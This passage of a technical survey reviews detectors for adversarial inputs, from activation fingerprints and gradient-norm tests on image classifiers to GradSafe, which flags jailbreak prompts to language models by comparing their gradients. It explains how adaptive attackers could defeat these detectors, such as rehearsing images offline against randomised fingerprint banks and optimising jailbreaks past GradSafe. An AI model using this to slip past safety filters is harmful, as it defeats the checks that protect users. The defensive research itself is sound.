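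The attacks were also mild. Both were static, and both limited the change to any single value to 0.01. Fisher and colleagues stopped each attack once the network had 70% confidence in the wrong class, which iterative FGSM normally reached after 3 to 10 of its 150 permitted steps. The method depends on neurons that the attack hasn't affected, and an attack that stops early affects fewer neurons. Stopping at 70% may also have given the attacked images unusually low confidence compared with the clean ones. A detector based only on confidence might therefore have caught many of them, but the experiment didn't test one. It also didn't test the method on an unseen attack, since the attacked images used to choose the groups came from the same attack as those in the test.

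### Drawing fingerprints at random to prevent rehearsal

Fisher and colleagues focus mainly on an attacker who tests images on an offline copy of the system and sends only those that pass. This works against any fixed detector that misses some attacks, and improving the detector only makes the search longer. They therefore propose a very large bank of fingerprints for each class, from which the defender draws a few at random for each new image, so that the attacker can't find out in advance which ones will be used.

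To their knowledge this was the first randomised detector meant for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, but Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020) had already proposed something close to it in *RAID*. *RAID* trains a pool of 32 classifiers, each on the activations of its own random set of 64 neurons, and picks one at random for each input. Eniser and colleagues argue that the pool can be as large as the defender likes, and that an image designed to pass one classifier may fail another. As with the ImageNet work, they support this by reasoning alone and did not run an adaptive attack on their detector, the usual test for such a claim.

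The ImageNet experiment uses the same 20 groups for every image of a class, so it doesn't test the random draw. Fisher and colleagues consider this kind of fixed detector inadequate. A large bank would have to include weaker groups than the best 20, so detection with a random draw would probably be worse.

Randomisation would still help the defender, because the attacker's failed attempts would take place on the live system. The lowest miss rate in the table is 1.3%. If each submission had an independent 1.3% chance of passing, the attacker would need about 77 tries on average (1/0.013), and 229 for a 95% chance of at least one success. At the 3.5% miss rate for ViT under PGD, the average falls to about 29. Almost every failure would raise an alarm, and a service that knows its users could block the sender long before the 77th try. An attacker with many accounts could get around the blocking.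 Against a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, an attacker would get 77 tries in under three seconds, although a single misread frame may do little harm.

All of this assumes that every adversarial image has the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that one image in 100 passes 90% of draws and the others pass 0.4%. The overall miss rate is still 1.3%, but rehearsal works again, because an attacker with a copy of the bank can make a few hundred images, run each through many random draws offline, and keep one that passes 90% of them. That image will usually get through in one or two submissions.

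The attacker could also use expectation over transformation to search for such images directly, by adding the average score over the whole bank to the loss. In *Output Randomization* (2021), an informed attacker overcame random noise in the classifier's output in a similar way, by averaging over a small number of samples. In the extreme case, an image whose late activations all match those of a genuine toucan passes every fingerprint in the bank, since each fingerprint is an average of those activations. Nobody appears to have tested whether an attacker can achieve this with changes too small to see.

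### Why sharing few neurons isn't independence

Fisher and colleagues expect the fingerprints to be almost independent because any two of them share very few neurons. Two random groups of 50 drawn from 5,000 neurons have, on average, half a neuron in common. But different neurons can respond to the same features of an image. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) compared pairs of random subsets, each with 20% of the neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet50. The two subsets represented images in very similar ways, with a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. These subsets had about 410 neurons and would have shared about a fifth of them, so the figure can't be applied directly to groups of 50, but it suggests that the same information is spread widely across the layer. The fingerprint method needs this spread, because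 otherwise random groups would contain no information about the class, but the spread also makes the groups less independent.

Averaging strengthens the correlation because it cancels the variation specific to each neuron and keeps the variation the neurons share. If pairs of neurons have an average correlation of only 0.02 across the images of a class, the averages of two non-overlapping groups of 50 neurons have a correlation of about 0.5. Twenty fingerprints with d = 1 and that much correlation would catch about 17% of attacks at 1% false positives, compared with 98% for independent fingerprints. The measured rates rule out this combination, so either the correlation is weaker or the chosen groups separate the images much better than d = 1.

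Neither possibility settles the security question of whether an adversarial image that passes one draw is more likely to pass the next. One could test this directly by running each attacked image through many draws and measuring how much the pass rate varies between images.

### Other signatures in a network's activity

Three detectors from 2026 look for more complex patterns than an average. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) turns each run of a network into a graph. The nodes are the neurons or channels with activation above a threshold, and the edges are the connections between them, with values derived from the learned weights. A second network, trained on graphs from clean and attacked inputs, classifies the graph. The idea is that an attack disturbs how activity passes from layer to layer, which a detector that treats each layer separately would miss.

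Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, use a much smaller graph, with four nodes that each summarise one stage of the network. They want the detector to keep working when the defender replaces the classifier. A bank of neuron groups would be useless after such a change, because the 500th neuron of the new network doesn't correspond to the 500th of the old one. GraphRectify keeps the part of the detector that analyses the graph and trains an adapter to make the new network's summaries fit that part. The adapter is guided by the old network's response to the same image, so the defender must keep running both networks.

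The same researchers also built a detector for vision-language models such as CLIP, which score how well an image matches a piece of text. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), they compare each image with 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, food and similar subjects. They reduce the scores to a profile of 43 numbers, some of which measure how much the response changes when they slightly shift or blur the image. A small network then classifies the profile.

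A signature can also come from the hardware. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) measures the power that a microcontroller draws while running a network and compares it statistically with the power drawn for benign inputs. The paper reports detecting 99.984% of FGSM, PGD and CW examples, with no false positives.

The detectors do well when they are tested on the same attack they were trained on. NeuroTrace's AUROC on CIFAR-10 is at least 0.994, and it catches 89 to 99% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. However, these attacks could change pixels by up to 0.3, about ten times the usual limit, and larger changes may well be easier to detect. Response profiles have an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.9995 across three datasets and three models, but they don't always improve on simpler methods. For one model on Tiny-ImageNet, the full profile reached 0.917 against CW, while the classifier's confidence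 alone reached 0.995.

The methods also vary widely in speed. A response profile takes about 30 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for the confidence score. Ben Hmida and Khan found that extracting one graph from a small image classifier took 16 to 21 seconds, though elsewhere in the paper they give the time as 15 to 25 milliseconds. They recommend the method mainly for audits and investigations after an incident, which is consistent with the longer time.

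#### Attacks the detector has not seen

Ben Hmida and Khan also trained NeuroTrace only on attacks that use the model's gradients and tested it on attacks that only send queries or transfer from other models, then did the reverse. It caught 93 to 100% of the attacked images at a 1% false-positive rate. However, those percentages are all consistent with test sets of 30 clean and 30 attacked images, and 30 clean images are too few to measure a rate that low.

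All of the image attacks in the ImageNet test of neuron groups also limited the change by L-infinity distance, so the results may not extend to attacks that use other distances. On CIFAR-10, Eniser and colleagues' detector had a perfect AUROC when they trained it on one L-infinity attack and tested it on another. When they tested it on attacks limited by L2 or L0 distance instead, the AUROC fell to 0.54 and 0.52, barely better than chance. Training on L2 attacks carried over much better, with an AUROC of at least 0.91 on the other two kinds.

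Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the response-profile detector more broadly, training it on PGD alone and trying it on four other attacks, including CW and one that warps the image instead of changing its colours. Its AUROC stayed between 0.90 and 0.998.

#### Attacks that take the detector into account

Ben Hmida and Khan acknowledge that they did not test NeuroTrace against adaptive attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested response profiles against detector-aware versions of PGD, CW and the warping attack. The mean AUROC was 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10, another set of small photographs, whereas the static versions had given 0.98 or more with the same type of image encoder. Four detectors based on distances between image representations did worse under the same conditions, with means from 0.65 to 0.75.

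The evaluation of GraphRectify used adaptive attacks throughout, including kinds absent from the detector's training, which used only PGD. GraphRectify's mean AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network and 0.299, well below chance, for the old detector without an adapter. With only 1% of the new training data, training from scratch worked better than GraphRectify.

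The attacks on GraphRectify may have been too weak to show how robust it is. The detector's AUROC was 0.836 against single-step FGSM but 0.912 against an attack with 100 steps, although a longer search should avoid detection at least as well. Vashagh and Razavi-Far gave the classifier's loss and the detector's loss equal, fixed weights. The classifier's loss has no upper limit, so a long attack can keep improving its total by making the wrong answer more confident, without getting better at evading the detector. Some of the single-step images may also have failed to fool the classifier and looked clean for that reason. An attack with better-chosen weights could well lower the 0.877.

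#### Backdoors

The experiments with neuron groups, NeuroTrace, GraphRectify and response profiles all concern altered inputs to a model that has not itself been tampered with. In a model with a backdoor, an image containing the trigger might still leave traces of its true class in the late layers, so groups of neurons could detect it. But an attacker who controls training can train the network to respond to the trigger as it does to real members of the chosen class, which might remove those traces.

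NeuroTrace's graphs contain values taken from the weights, but the weights are the same for every input, and the second network learns to tell one input from another. If someone tampered with the model before the defender collected the training graphs, the altered weights would appear in both the clean and the attacked examples, and the detector would learn to treat them as normal.

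## Tests on the weight gradient: GraN, GradID and GradSafe

A network computes its activations as an input passes forward through it. A weight gradient adds information from the backward pass, in which an error signal travels from the output back to the earlier layers.

The defender does not have the true label and so must measure the error against a substitute, such as the class the network predicts or a made-up target. This choice largely determines what the defender can learn from the gradient.

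### The gradient at the last layer

Let h be the vector of activations entering a classifier's last layer. The layer computes the logits z = Wh + b, and softmax turns them into probabilities p. For label y, the cross-entropy loss is L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ exp(zₖ). The error signal at the output is the gradient of L with respect to the logits, which equals p − e_y, where e_y is the vector with 1 at class y and 0 elsewhere.

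A weight Wᵢⱼ affects the loss only through zᵢ, and zᵢ changes by hⱼ for each unit of change in Wᵢⱼ. So the gradient for the whole weight matrix is

∇_W L = (p − e_y)hᵀ

and its entry in row i and column j is the i-th error times the j-th activation. The L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of all entries, then splits into two factors:

‖∇_W L‖₁ = ‖p − e_y‖₁ · ‖h‖₁ = 2(1 − p_y) · ‖h‖₁

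The last step holds because the error on class y is 1 − p_y, and the other probabilities add up to the same amount.

Suppose two inputs have the same ‖h‖₁ and the detector uses the predicted class as y. The network gives probabilities of (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) for the first and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for the second. The first factor is then 0.1 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.2 for the first input and 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1 for the second, so the second gradient is five times as large. A detector that treats large gradients as suspicious would flag the second input before the first. But the first could be an adversarial example from an attack that continued after the label changed, and the second could be a clean photograph of something hard to recognise. With the predicted class as the label, the norm at the last layer is the network's lack of confidence multiplied by the size of its activations, so a confident adversarial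 example can look safer than a clean image.

As p − e_y shrinks towards zero, the gradients in earlier layers shrink too, because their error signals are p − e_y multiplied by matrices that depend on the weights and on which neurons are active.

Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018), in *Gradient Similarity*, measured how often attacks lengthen the weight gradient on CIFAR2, which consists of two classes picked at random from CIFAR-10. The adversarial version had a longer gradient than the original for at least 88% of images under BIM-a, JSMA, CW and DeepFool, compared with 21% under FGSM and 2% under BIM-b, which carries on for a fixed number of steps. Their explanation is that most attacks stop near the class boundary, where a small change in the weights changes the loss a lot, whereas BIM-b pushes images well past it.

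### GraN: blurring the input first

GraN is a detector for images that a network has misclassified, whether or not an attacker caused the mistake. Lust and Condurache (2020), in *GraN*, designed it for uses such as automated driving, where there is little memory or computing time to spare. The detector works in five steps:

1. Run the network on the input x and record the predicted class y.
2. Blur x slightly to get x̃, and run the network on x̃.
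3. Compute the loss of the output for x̃ against the class y that the network predicted for x, and backpropagate it to get the weight gradient.
4. Replace the gradient of each layer by its L1 norm, which leaves a list of n numbers.
5. Feed the list to a logistic regression with n + 1 parameters, which gives the probability that the network misclassified x.

The blur helps GraN detect adversarial examples that the network classifies with high confidence. Suppose an attacked image of a goldfish gets the label "toucan" with a probability of 0.99. Without blurring, the factor 2(1 − p_y) is only 0.02. If blurring destroys part of the attacker's pattern and the probability of "toucan" falls to 0.30, the factor rises to 1.4, which is 70 times larger. The same blur should barely lower the probability for a real image of a toucan. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.97, the factor rises only to 0.06. With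 the blur, the gradient measures how far the prediction for the blurred image is from the original label. Like NeuralFP, GraN checks how the output responds to a small change in the input.

The blur is light, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the unit is one pixel, each pixel keeps about 84% of its own value and takes the rest from its neighbours. If an adversarial pattern survives the blur, the network's output is still confident and the gradient is still small, so the blur hasn't helped the detector.

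Lust and Condurache found that blurring improves GraN's results but "is not essential" for it to work. This is a little surprising, because confident examples have such small gradients. The logistic regression probably explains it. They train a separate one for each attack, so it can learn to flag small gradients if that attack produces them, which a fixed rule that flags large gradients could not do.

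#### Results against LID

Lust and Condurache compared their detector with LID, which estimates how quickly an input's number of neighbours grows with distance in each layer. They used the LID paper's networks and attack settings. Their third dataset, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers. The last two columns of the table cover mistakes made without an attacker. "Misclassified" means ordinary test images that the network got wrong, and "noisy" means images with enough random noise added that the network misclassified half of them. All figures are AUROCs.

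| Dataset and detector | FGSM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | CW | Misclassified | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LID | 1.0000 | 0.9970 | 0.9999 | 0.9925 | 0.9987 | 0.9735 | 0.9633 |
| MNIST, GraN | 0.9951 | 0.9846 | 0.9919 | 0.9578 | 0.9203 | 0.9325 | 0.9396 |
| CIFAR-10, LID | 0.9920 | 0.8224 | 1.0000 | 0.9881 | 0.9920 | 0.8725 | 0.8174 |
| CIFAR-10, GraN | 0.9882 | 0.8470 | 0.9974 | 0.9942 | 0.9990 | 0.8930 | 0.8921 |
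| SVHN, LID | 0.9999 | 0.8726 | 0.9998 | 0.9776 | 0.9734 | 0.8349 | 0.8081 |
| SVHN, GraN | 0.9998 | 0.9194 | 0.9996 | 0.9907 | 0.9991 | 0.9186 | 0.8775 |

LID outperforms GraN in all seven columns for MNIST, while GraN outperforms LID in five of seven for each of the other datasets. Lust and Condurache suggest that a network for a task as simple as MNIST relies on a few features and that an attack can change all of them, leaving none inconsistent with the wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, GraN's AUROC against attacks ranges from 0.8470 for BIM-a to 0.9990 for CW.

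GraN is also much smaller than LID. For CIFAR-10, it needs 35 parameters besides the classifier's own, while LID needs 307,266, nearly all of them pixel values from the 100 training images it keeps for comparison. GraN took 0.5% of LID's computing time. If LID stored the activations for those images instead of recomputing them, GraN would still take less than half as long.

Lust and Condurache trained on 80% of each attack's images and tested on the remaining 20%, so the table's AUROCs don't measure detection of unfamiliar attacks. The attacks were static, meaning they weren't adapted to the detector. An attacker who knew about the blur could search for an image that has the same wrong label before and after blurring. The figures also depend on who sets up the comparison. LID's AUROC against FGSM on CIFAR-10 is 0.992 here but was about 0.82 in the NeuralFP tests.

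GraN reaches 0.893 in the column for misclassified images on CIFAR-10, so it will flag many clean images that the network gets wrong. Those alarms may well be useful in a driver-assistance system, but someone looking for attackers would count them as false positives. The five attack columns don't include these false positives because their clean images are all correctly classified.

GraN would probably miss a backdoor. As in the logistic model with a backdoor, the gradient is small when the network classifies a triggered input confidently, and a trigger such as a sticker is far too large for this blur to remove. Blurring might remove a very faint trigger pattern, and GraN could then detect the input.

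### Gradients towards a label that no image has

A defender can measure the error against a target that fits no genuine image, rather than against the predicted class. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduces GradNorm, which uses a uniform target that gives each of the C classes probability 1/C. GradNorm is meant to detect images unlike anything in the training data, such as photographs of objects that belong to none of the classes.

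Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform target u to the network's output p, which differs from cross-entropy with that target only by a constant. The error signal is therefore p − u, and the L1 norm of the last layer's gradient is ‖p − u‖₁ · ‖h‖₁. For the earlier outputs (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), ‖p − u‖₁ is 1.13 and 0.47 respectively, so the confident output now has the larger gradient, by a factor of about 2.4.

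GradNorm thus reverses the usual rule and treats a small gradient as suspicious. Huang and colleagues confirmed on ImageNet that familiar images had larger gradients than unfamiliar ones with the uniform target, and smaller gradients when the target was the predicted class. In the latter case, the two groups overlapped heavily.

The main test of GradNorm used a ResNet trained on ImageNet and measured how well the method separated ImageNet photographs from four collections of other images: plants and animals, scenes, places and textures. When GradNorm accepted 95% of the ImageNet photographs, it also accepted 54.7% of the other images, averaged over the four collections. The best of the older methods accepted 71.0%. Each factor on its own did no better than that, with 71.0% for ‖h‖₁ and 73.2% for ‖p − u‖₁, so the product contains information that neither the activations nor the output provides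 alone. Using the gradients of all layers raised the average to 69.4%. A larger network also gave worse results, with an average of 66.2% for the largest one tested.

These tests used unfamiliar images, and their results don't carry over to adversarial ones. An attack that makes the network very sure of a wrong class pushes p away from uniform. This produces a large gradient, which under GradNorm would indicate a familiar input. If the target is the predicted class instead of the uniform distribution, the rule is reversed and a small norm indicates familiarity. The norm for the same adversarial input would then be small, so the input would pass that test too.

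#### Confounding labels

A third kind of target puts a 1 at every class. *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020), by Lee and AlRegib, uses the term "confounding label" for any label of a kind the network never saw in training. The aim was to avoid needing either a true label or a separate gradient for every possible class.

*Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) applied the all-ones label to adversarial images. Its loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. If the network applies a sigmoid to each logit to get a probability ŷᵢ, as is usual for this loss, the error signal for class i is (ŷᵢ − 1)/C, where C is the number of classes. When the network gives one class out of ten a probability near 1 and the rest probabilities near 0, the errors for those nine are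 still close to their maximum size. The signal therefore doesn't fade as confidence grows, and the gradient norms then depend more on the activations and on how each layer passes the signal back.

The detector computes the squared L2 norm of the gradient for each set of weights and biases, and a small two-layer network uses these norms to classify the input. On CIFAR-10, with six attacks and two classifiers, the detector's AUROC was between 0.896 and 0.985. The closest competitor, which measures how far an image's activations lie from the average for each class, was nearly perfect against FGSM and BIM. Against PGD on the ResNet classifier, it reached 0.760 at best, compared with 0.958 for the gradient detector.

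Lee and colleagues also tested the classifier's confidence as a detector, and it scored between 0.497 and 0.604. If those scores are right, their attacked images were about as confidently classified as clean ones, and the gradients contained information that the output lacked. This is odd for CW, because that attack in its ordinary form stops just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low. A high setting for CW's confidence parameter would explain the result.

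*Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) compared several confounding label designs, and the all-ones label did best in 7 of 10 cases. Labels that combine only the few most likely classes were the least useful for detecting adversarial images, perhaps because they differ too little from the network's own prediction.

As with GraN, the small network is trained on examples of the attack it will face. Huang and colleagues criticize the 2020 version of the method for training on the same unfamiliar images it was later tested on. When they trained it on random noise instead, its rate of wrongly accepted images was 15.45 percentage points higher than GradNorm's.

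### GradID: the dimension of a set of gradients

*GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) measures how the gradients of many inputs are arranged in space, whereas a norm measures only the size of a gradient. It uses the gradients' intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe where they lie. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 2 because two coordinates are enough to identify any point on it.

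One way to estimate the dimension uses only the distances T₁ and T₂ from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The estimate at that point is

d = 1 / ln(T₂/T₁)

In a space with many dimensions, volume grows quickly with distance, so the second neighbour tends to be hardly farther away than the first. The estimate is 5.5 dimensions if T₂ is 1.2 times T₁, and 1.4 if T₂ is twice T₁. Averaging over all points gives an estimate for the whole set. A second estimator uses ten neighbours in a similar way.

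Razmjoo and colleagues expect the weight gradients of a set of adversarial inputs to have a lower dimension than those of a set of clean inputs. They cite earlier work suggesting that adversarial inputs lie in narrow, steep regions of the loss, and argue that this forces the gradients into fewer directions. They first use the idea to test whole batches of data. In their simulation, a server receives gradients from five clients, four of which have made their images adversarial, and compares the dimension of each client's gradients with that of a trusted set. On SVHN, this identified the malicious clients with over 95% accuracy.

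To judge a single input, the defender estimates the dimension of a reference set of gradients from clean images, then adds the new input's gradient and estimates the dimension again. The defender accepts the input if the new estimate falls between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the values for clean images.

One gradient among many cannot change the average much unless its estimate is extreme. Suppose 50 reference gradients have an average estimate of 10. If the new gradient has an estimate of 2 and doesn't alter its neighbours' estimates, the average falls to 9.84. If the new gradient instead lies far from the others, with its two nearest neighbours at distances of 10 and 10.1, the ratio of those distances is close to 1, so its estimate is about 100 and the average rises to 11.8. An isolated gradient therefore raises the average, although the theory about sets predicts that attacks lower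 it. This may be why the test rejects inputs that move the average too far in either direction.

The two-neighbour estimator has another weakness in this role, which is that a few points whose two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away can dominate the result. This happens because, if the dimension is d, ln(T₂/T₁) follows an exponential distribution with rate d, and the reciprocal of such a quantity has no finite average. Averaging the logarithms before taking the reciprocal avoids the problem.

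#### The reported detection rates

The table shows the percentage of adversarial images that GradID detected, using gradients from the last layer of a ResNet-18. COCO is a collection of everyday photographs, from which Razmjoo and colleagues took 4,952 that each had a single label. HM, a detector that measures how deep a point lies inside a cloud of data, had the highest detection rates of the ten older methods they list.

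| Dataset and detector | FGSM | PGD | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, GradID | 96.4 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 92.7 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, HM | 86.9 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 80.6 | 77.9 |
| COCO, GradID | 93.9 | 95.3 | 86.2 | 85.4 | 87.6 |
| COCO, HM | 85.6 | 89.6 | 84.9 | 78.3 | 75.8 |

The tables don't include a false-positive rate, but the acceptance rule implies one. Razmjoo and colleagues set the thresholds at the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scores of 1,000 clean images. A tenth of those images fall below the range and a tenth above it, so the detector should wrongly reject about 20% of new clean images. For a service with one million inputs and 100 attacks, that means nearly 200,000 false alarms, and even with perfect detection only about one alarm in 2,000 would be real. To lower the false-positive rate to 1%, the defender would have to accept everything between the 0.5th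 and 99.5th percentiles. That would also let more adversarial images through, but we can't calculate how many more from the reported rates.

In a separate test on SVHN against PGD and AutoAttack, the detector's overall accuracy was 85.4%. If half of the images were clean and the detector rejected 20% of those clean images, it caught about 91% of the attacks.

The comparison with older methods is hard to check. Razmjoo and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on whether adversarial examples are inevitable as the source of the older methods' figures, but most of those methods were published after it. Judging by its title, one of them is an attack on radio signal classifiers rather than a detector.

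#### Which label the test uses

The single-input algorithm takes a pair (x*, y*), where y* is the label. A defender who knew the true label could just compare it with the prediction and would not need a detector.

The gradient is very different depending on whether the predicted class or the true class is used as the label y*. Suppose an attacker has moved an image from class 2 to class 1, and the output is (0.9, 0.08, 0.02). With the predicted class, the factor 2(1 − p_y) is 0.2, the same as for a clean image classified with 90% confidence. With the true class, it is 1.84. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the true label by design, so a gradient computed from that label already reflects the attack's effect.

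Razmjoo and colleagues define the loss with the true label, and they compute the gradients of attacked images with the original image's label. If the experiments followed these definitions, the table shows how well the test works when the true label is supplied. This is less of a problem for the test on batches, because clients who contribute training data also send labels, although a malicious client could send false ones.

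The attacks were also fairly weak. PGD could change each value by at most 0.01, about a third of the usual limit on CIFAR-10, but its step size was 0.02, twice that limit. Each step therefore moves every value with a non-zero gradient to one end of its permitted range, so the attack can't make fine adjustments. Razmjoo and colleagues say they focus on non-adaptive attacks and leave stronger ones to future work.

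### Using the gradient's direction

A gradient has a direction as well as a length, and the direction doesn't fade when the network is confident. For the two outputs in the first example, p − e_y is (−0.1, 0.08, 0.02) and (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The second is exactly five times the first, so they point the same way. The cosine similarity of two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, ignores this difference in length. At the last layer it is the product of two cosines, one between the error signals and one between the activations:

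cos(∇_W L, ∇_W L*) = cos(p − e_y, p* − e_y*) · cos(h, h*)

The error signals for an adversarial "toucan" and a genuine one may well be similar, but the activations may differ. If they do, the cosine similarity between the two weight gradients will be low, however confident the network is.

Dhaliwal and Shintre used this signal in 2018. They started from influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how the loss on a test input would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The formula is −∇L(x′)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(x*), where x′ is the test input, x* is the training example, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Because working with H takes a lot of computation, they dropped it and kept the dot product of the two weight gradients, which they call gradient similarity.

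To justify this, they compared ∇L with H⁻¹∇L for 1,000 MNIST training images and found the two vectors nearly parallel, with cosines of at least 0.999. They say they don't know why. They used an approximation of H⁻¹, which could explain part of the agreement.

For a fixed training example, the dot product depends on the length of the test input's gradient and its cosine with the training gradient. The table gives the share of adversarial images whose gradient is longer than the original's, and the share whose highest cosine with any training example is lower than the original's.

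| Attack | MNIST, longer | MNIST, lower cosine | CIFAR2, longer | CIFAR2, lower cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95% | 93% | 21% | 69% |
| BIM-a | 98% | 97% | 93% | 79% |
| BIM-b | 64% | 93% | 2% | 64% |
| JSMA | 99% | 98% | 99% | 87% |
| CW | 99% | 98% | 88% | 82% |
| DeepFool | 99% | 98% | 100% | 84% |

The cosine fell in most cases under every attack, including the two that gradient length fails to detect. The difference between the two measures was larger on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps for training malware detectors, where all the attacked apps had a lower cosine but at most half had a longer gradient. The short gradients under BIM-b indicate that Dhaliwal and Shintre used the predicted label, since BIM-b increases the loss on the true label.

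Their detector was a logistic regression on an input's cosines with a fixed set of training examples. Its AUROC against static attacks was at least 0.99 on all three datasets. They also trained the detector with one attack left out at a time, a test that GraN's evaluation lacks. Accuracy on the missing attack was above 93% except for BIM-b on MNIST, where it was 78%.

Dhaliwal and Shintre then attacked the detector with full knowledge of it. The attacker picked a training image as a guide and searched for a misclassified input whose gradient was short and pointed the same way as the guide's. For this test they used a simpler detector, with one threshold for the gradient's length and another for the highest cosine. On MNIST its AUROC was still between 0.87 and 0.96, and most attacks needed larger changes to the image than the static attacks had. On CIFAR2 its AUROC fell to between 0.50 and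 0.59. They suggest that they had too few training examples for comparison and that natural photographs vary too much. MNIST's handwritten digits are an unusually easy case for many detectors, so the CIFAR2 result is probably more representative.

Such experiments are small partly because storing the gradients takes a lot of space. Each gradient has as many entries as the network has weights, and the defender needs one for every training example in the comparison. Dhaliwal and Shintre reduced CIFAR-10 to two classes because an accurate network for all ten would have had too many parameters for their computers.

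Because the method compares inputs with training examples, it could miss a backdoor. If the attacker poisoned the training data, the defender's examples may include stamped images with the attacker's label. A triggered input would then closely match those images, and its high cosine would make it look genuine. The matches could still help a suspicious defender find the poisoned images.

### GradSafe: gradients of prompts to a language model

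*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar comparison to language models. It aims to detect requests for harmful text, including jailbreak prompts, which are worded to make the model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Such a prompt is usually not a slight alteration of a harmless one, so the distance limits for adversarial examples don't apply. *GradSafe* takes its reference gradients from known unsafe prompts, whereas Dhaliwal and Shintre compared inputs with genuine data.

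A language model is a classifier whose classes are the possible next words or word pieces, so the formula for the last layer holds here too. Because the correct label is unknown, GradSafe pairs every prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss on that reply. Changing the weights in the direction opposite to this gradient would make the model more likely to comply. Xie and colleagues suppose that, for an unsafe prompt, this change would mostly undo the model's safety training and would therefore look similar for all unsafe prompts.

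The defender prepares the test with only four prompts, two safe and two unsafe. The safe ones ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets.

1. Compute the weight gradient for each of the four prompts with the reply "Sure".
2. Cut the gradient of every weight matrix into its rows and columns. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, this gives about 2.5 million slices.
3. For each slice, average the two unsafe gradients to get a reference, and compute the cosine of each prompt's slice with it.
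4. Keep the slices for which the average cosine of the unsafe prompts exceeds that of the safe prompts by more than 1.
5. For a new prompt, compute the gradient with "Sure", take the cosine with the reference in each of these slices, and flag the prompt if the average is above 0.25.

The gap of 1 is a strict requirement. A cosine can't be higher than 1, so the safe prompts' average cosine must be negative in every slice that remains, meaning their gradients point away from the reference on average. A gap of 0.5 would be too easy to reach, because each unsafe gradient is part of the average it is compared with. Even two unrelated gradients of equal length have a cosine of about 0.71 with their own average. More than half of all slices pass at 0.5, but only 11.8% of the rows and 3.5% of the columns, about 200,000 slices, pass at 1.

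#### Results on two collections of prompts

ToxicChat contains about 10,000 prompts from real users, half of them for testing. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that look dangerous. Xie and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where recall means the detection rate. Unlike the AUROC, the AUPRC depends on how common unsafe prompts are, so random guessing would score about 0.44 on XSTest.

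| Detector | ToxicChat: AUPRC | ToxicChat: precision, recall | XSTest: AUPRC | XSTest: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 0.755 | 0.753, 0.667 | 0.936 | 0.856, 0.950 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.744, 0.396 | 0.889 | 0.813, 0.825 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.604 | 0.815, 0.145 | 0.779 | 0.878, 0.430 |
| GPT-4, asked directly | – | 0.475, 0.831 | – | 0.878, 0.970 |
| Llama 2, asked directly | – | 0.241, 0.822 | – | 0.509, 0.990 |

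GradSafe, which uses four prompts and no training, did better than Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples to recognise unsafe text. It also did far better than asking Llama 2 whether a prompt is safe, although both methods use the same weights. When asked directly, Llama 2 flagged nearly every unsafe prompt in XSTest, but about half of the prompts it flagged were safe. The gradients seem to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones more precisely than the model's written answers do. GPT-4, a much larger model, was slightly better than GradSafe on XSTest.

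GradSafe's error rates are still high for a filter. It misses a third of the unsafe prompts in ToxicChat. The figures for XSTest work out to 190 unsafe prompts caught and 32 safe ones wrongly flagged, a false-positive rate of 12.8%. XSTest's safe prompts are deliberately difficult, so the false-positive rate on everyday requests should be lower.

Several variations on the method support the idea that the gradient reflects safety training. When Xie and colleagues treated the whole gradient as one long vector instead of selecting slices, the AUPRC on ToxicChat fell from 0.755 to 0.633. On XSTest, the reply "I'm sorry" worked nearly as well as "Sure" (0.914 and 0.936), while the neutral reply "I" gave only 0.687. The choice of unsafe prompts made some difference. With random pairs of prompts from a pool of ten, the mean AUPRC on XSTest was 0.911 (standard deviation 0.042), and with all ten it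 was 0.932.

A defender with labelled data can replace the plain average with a logistic regression on the cosines, which raised the AUPRC on ToxicChat to 0.816. With a fifth of the available training data, the regression matched a Llama Guard further fine-tuned on all of it.

#### Later evaluations and stronger attacks

Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" as synonyms, but their tests consist largely of plain requests. ToxicChat includes some jailbreaks, and XSTest's prompts are short and direct. An attacker who optimises a prompt until the model agrees to answer may produce gradients that differ from those of a plain request. The loss on "Sure" would then be low. The cosine ignores the gradient's length, but the gradient's direction could also change. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the detector may lead to adaptive attacks, but they did not test any.

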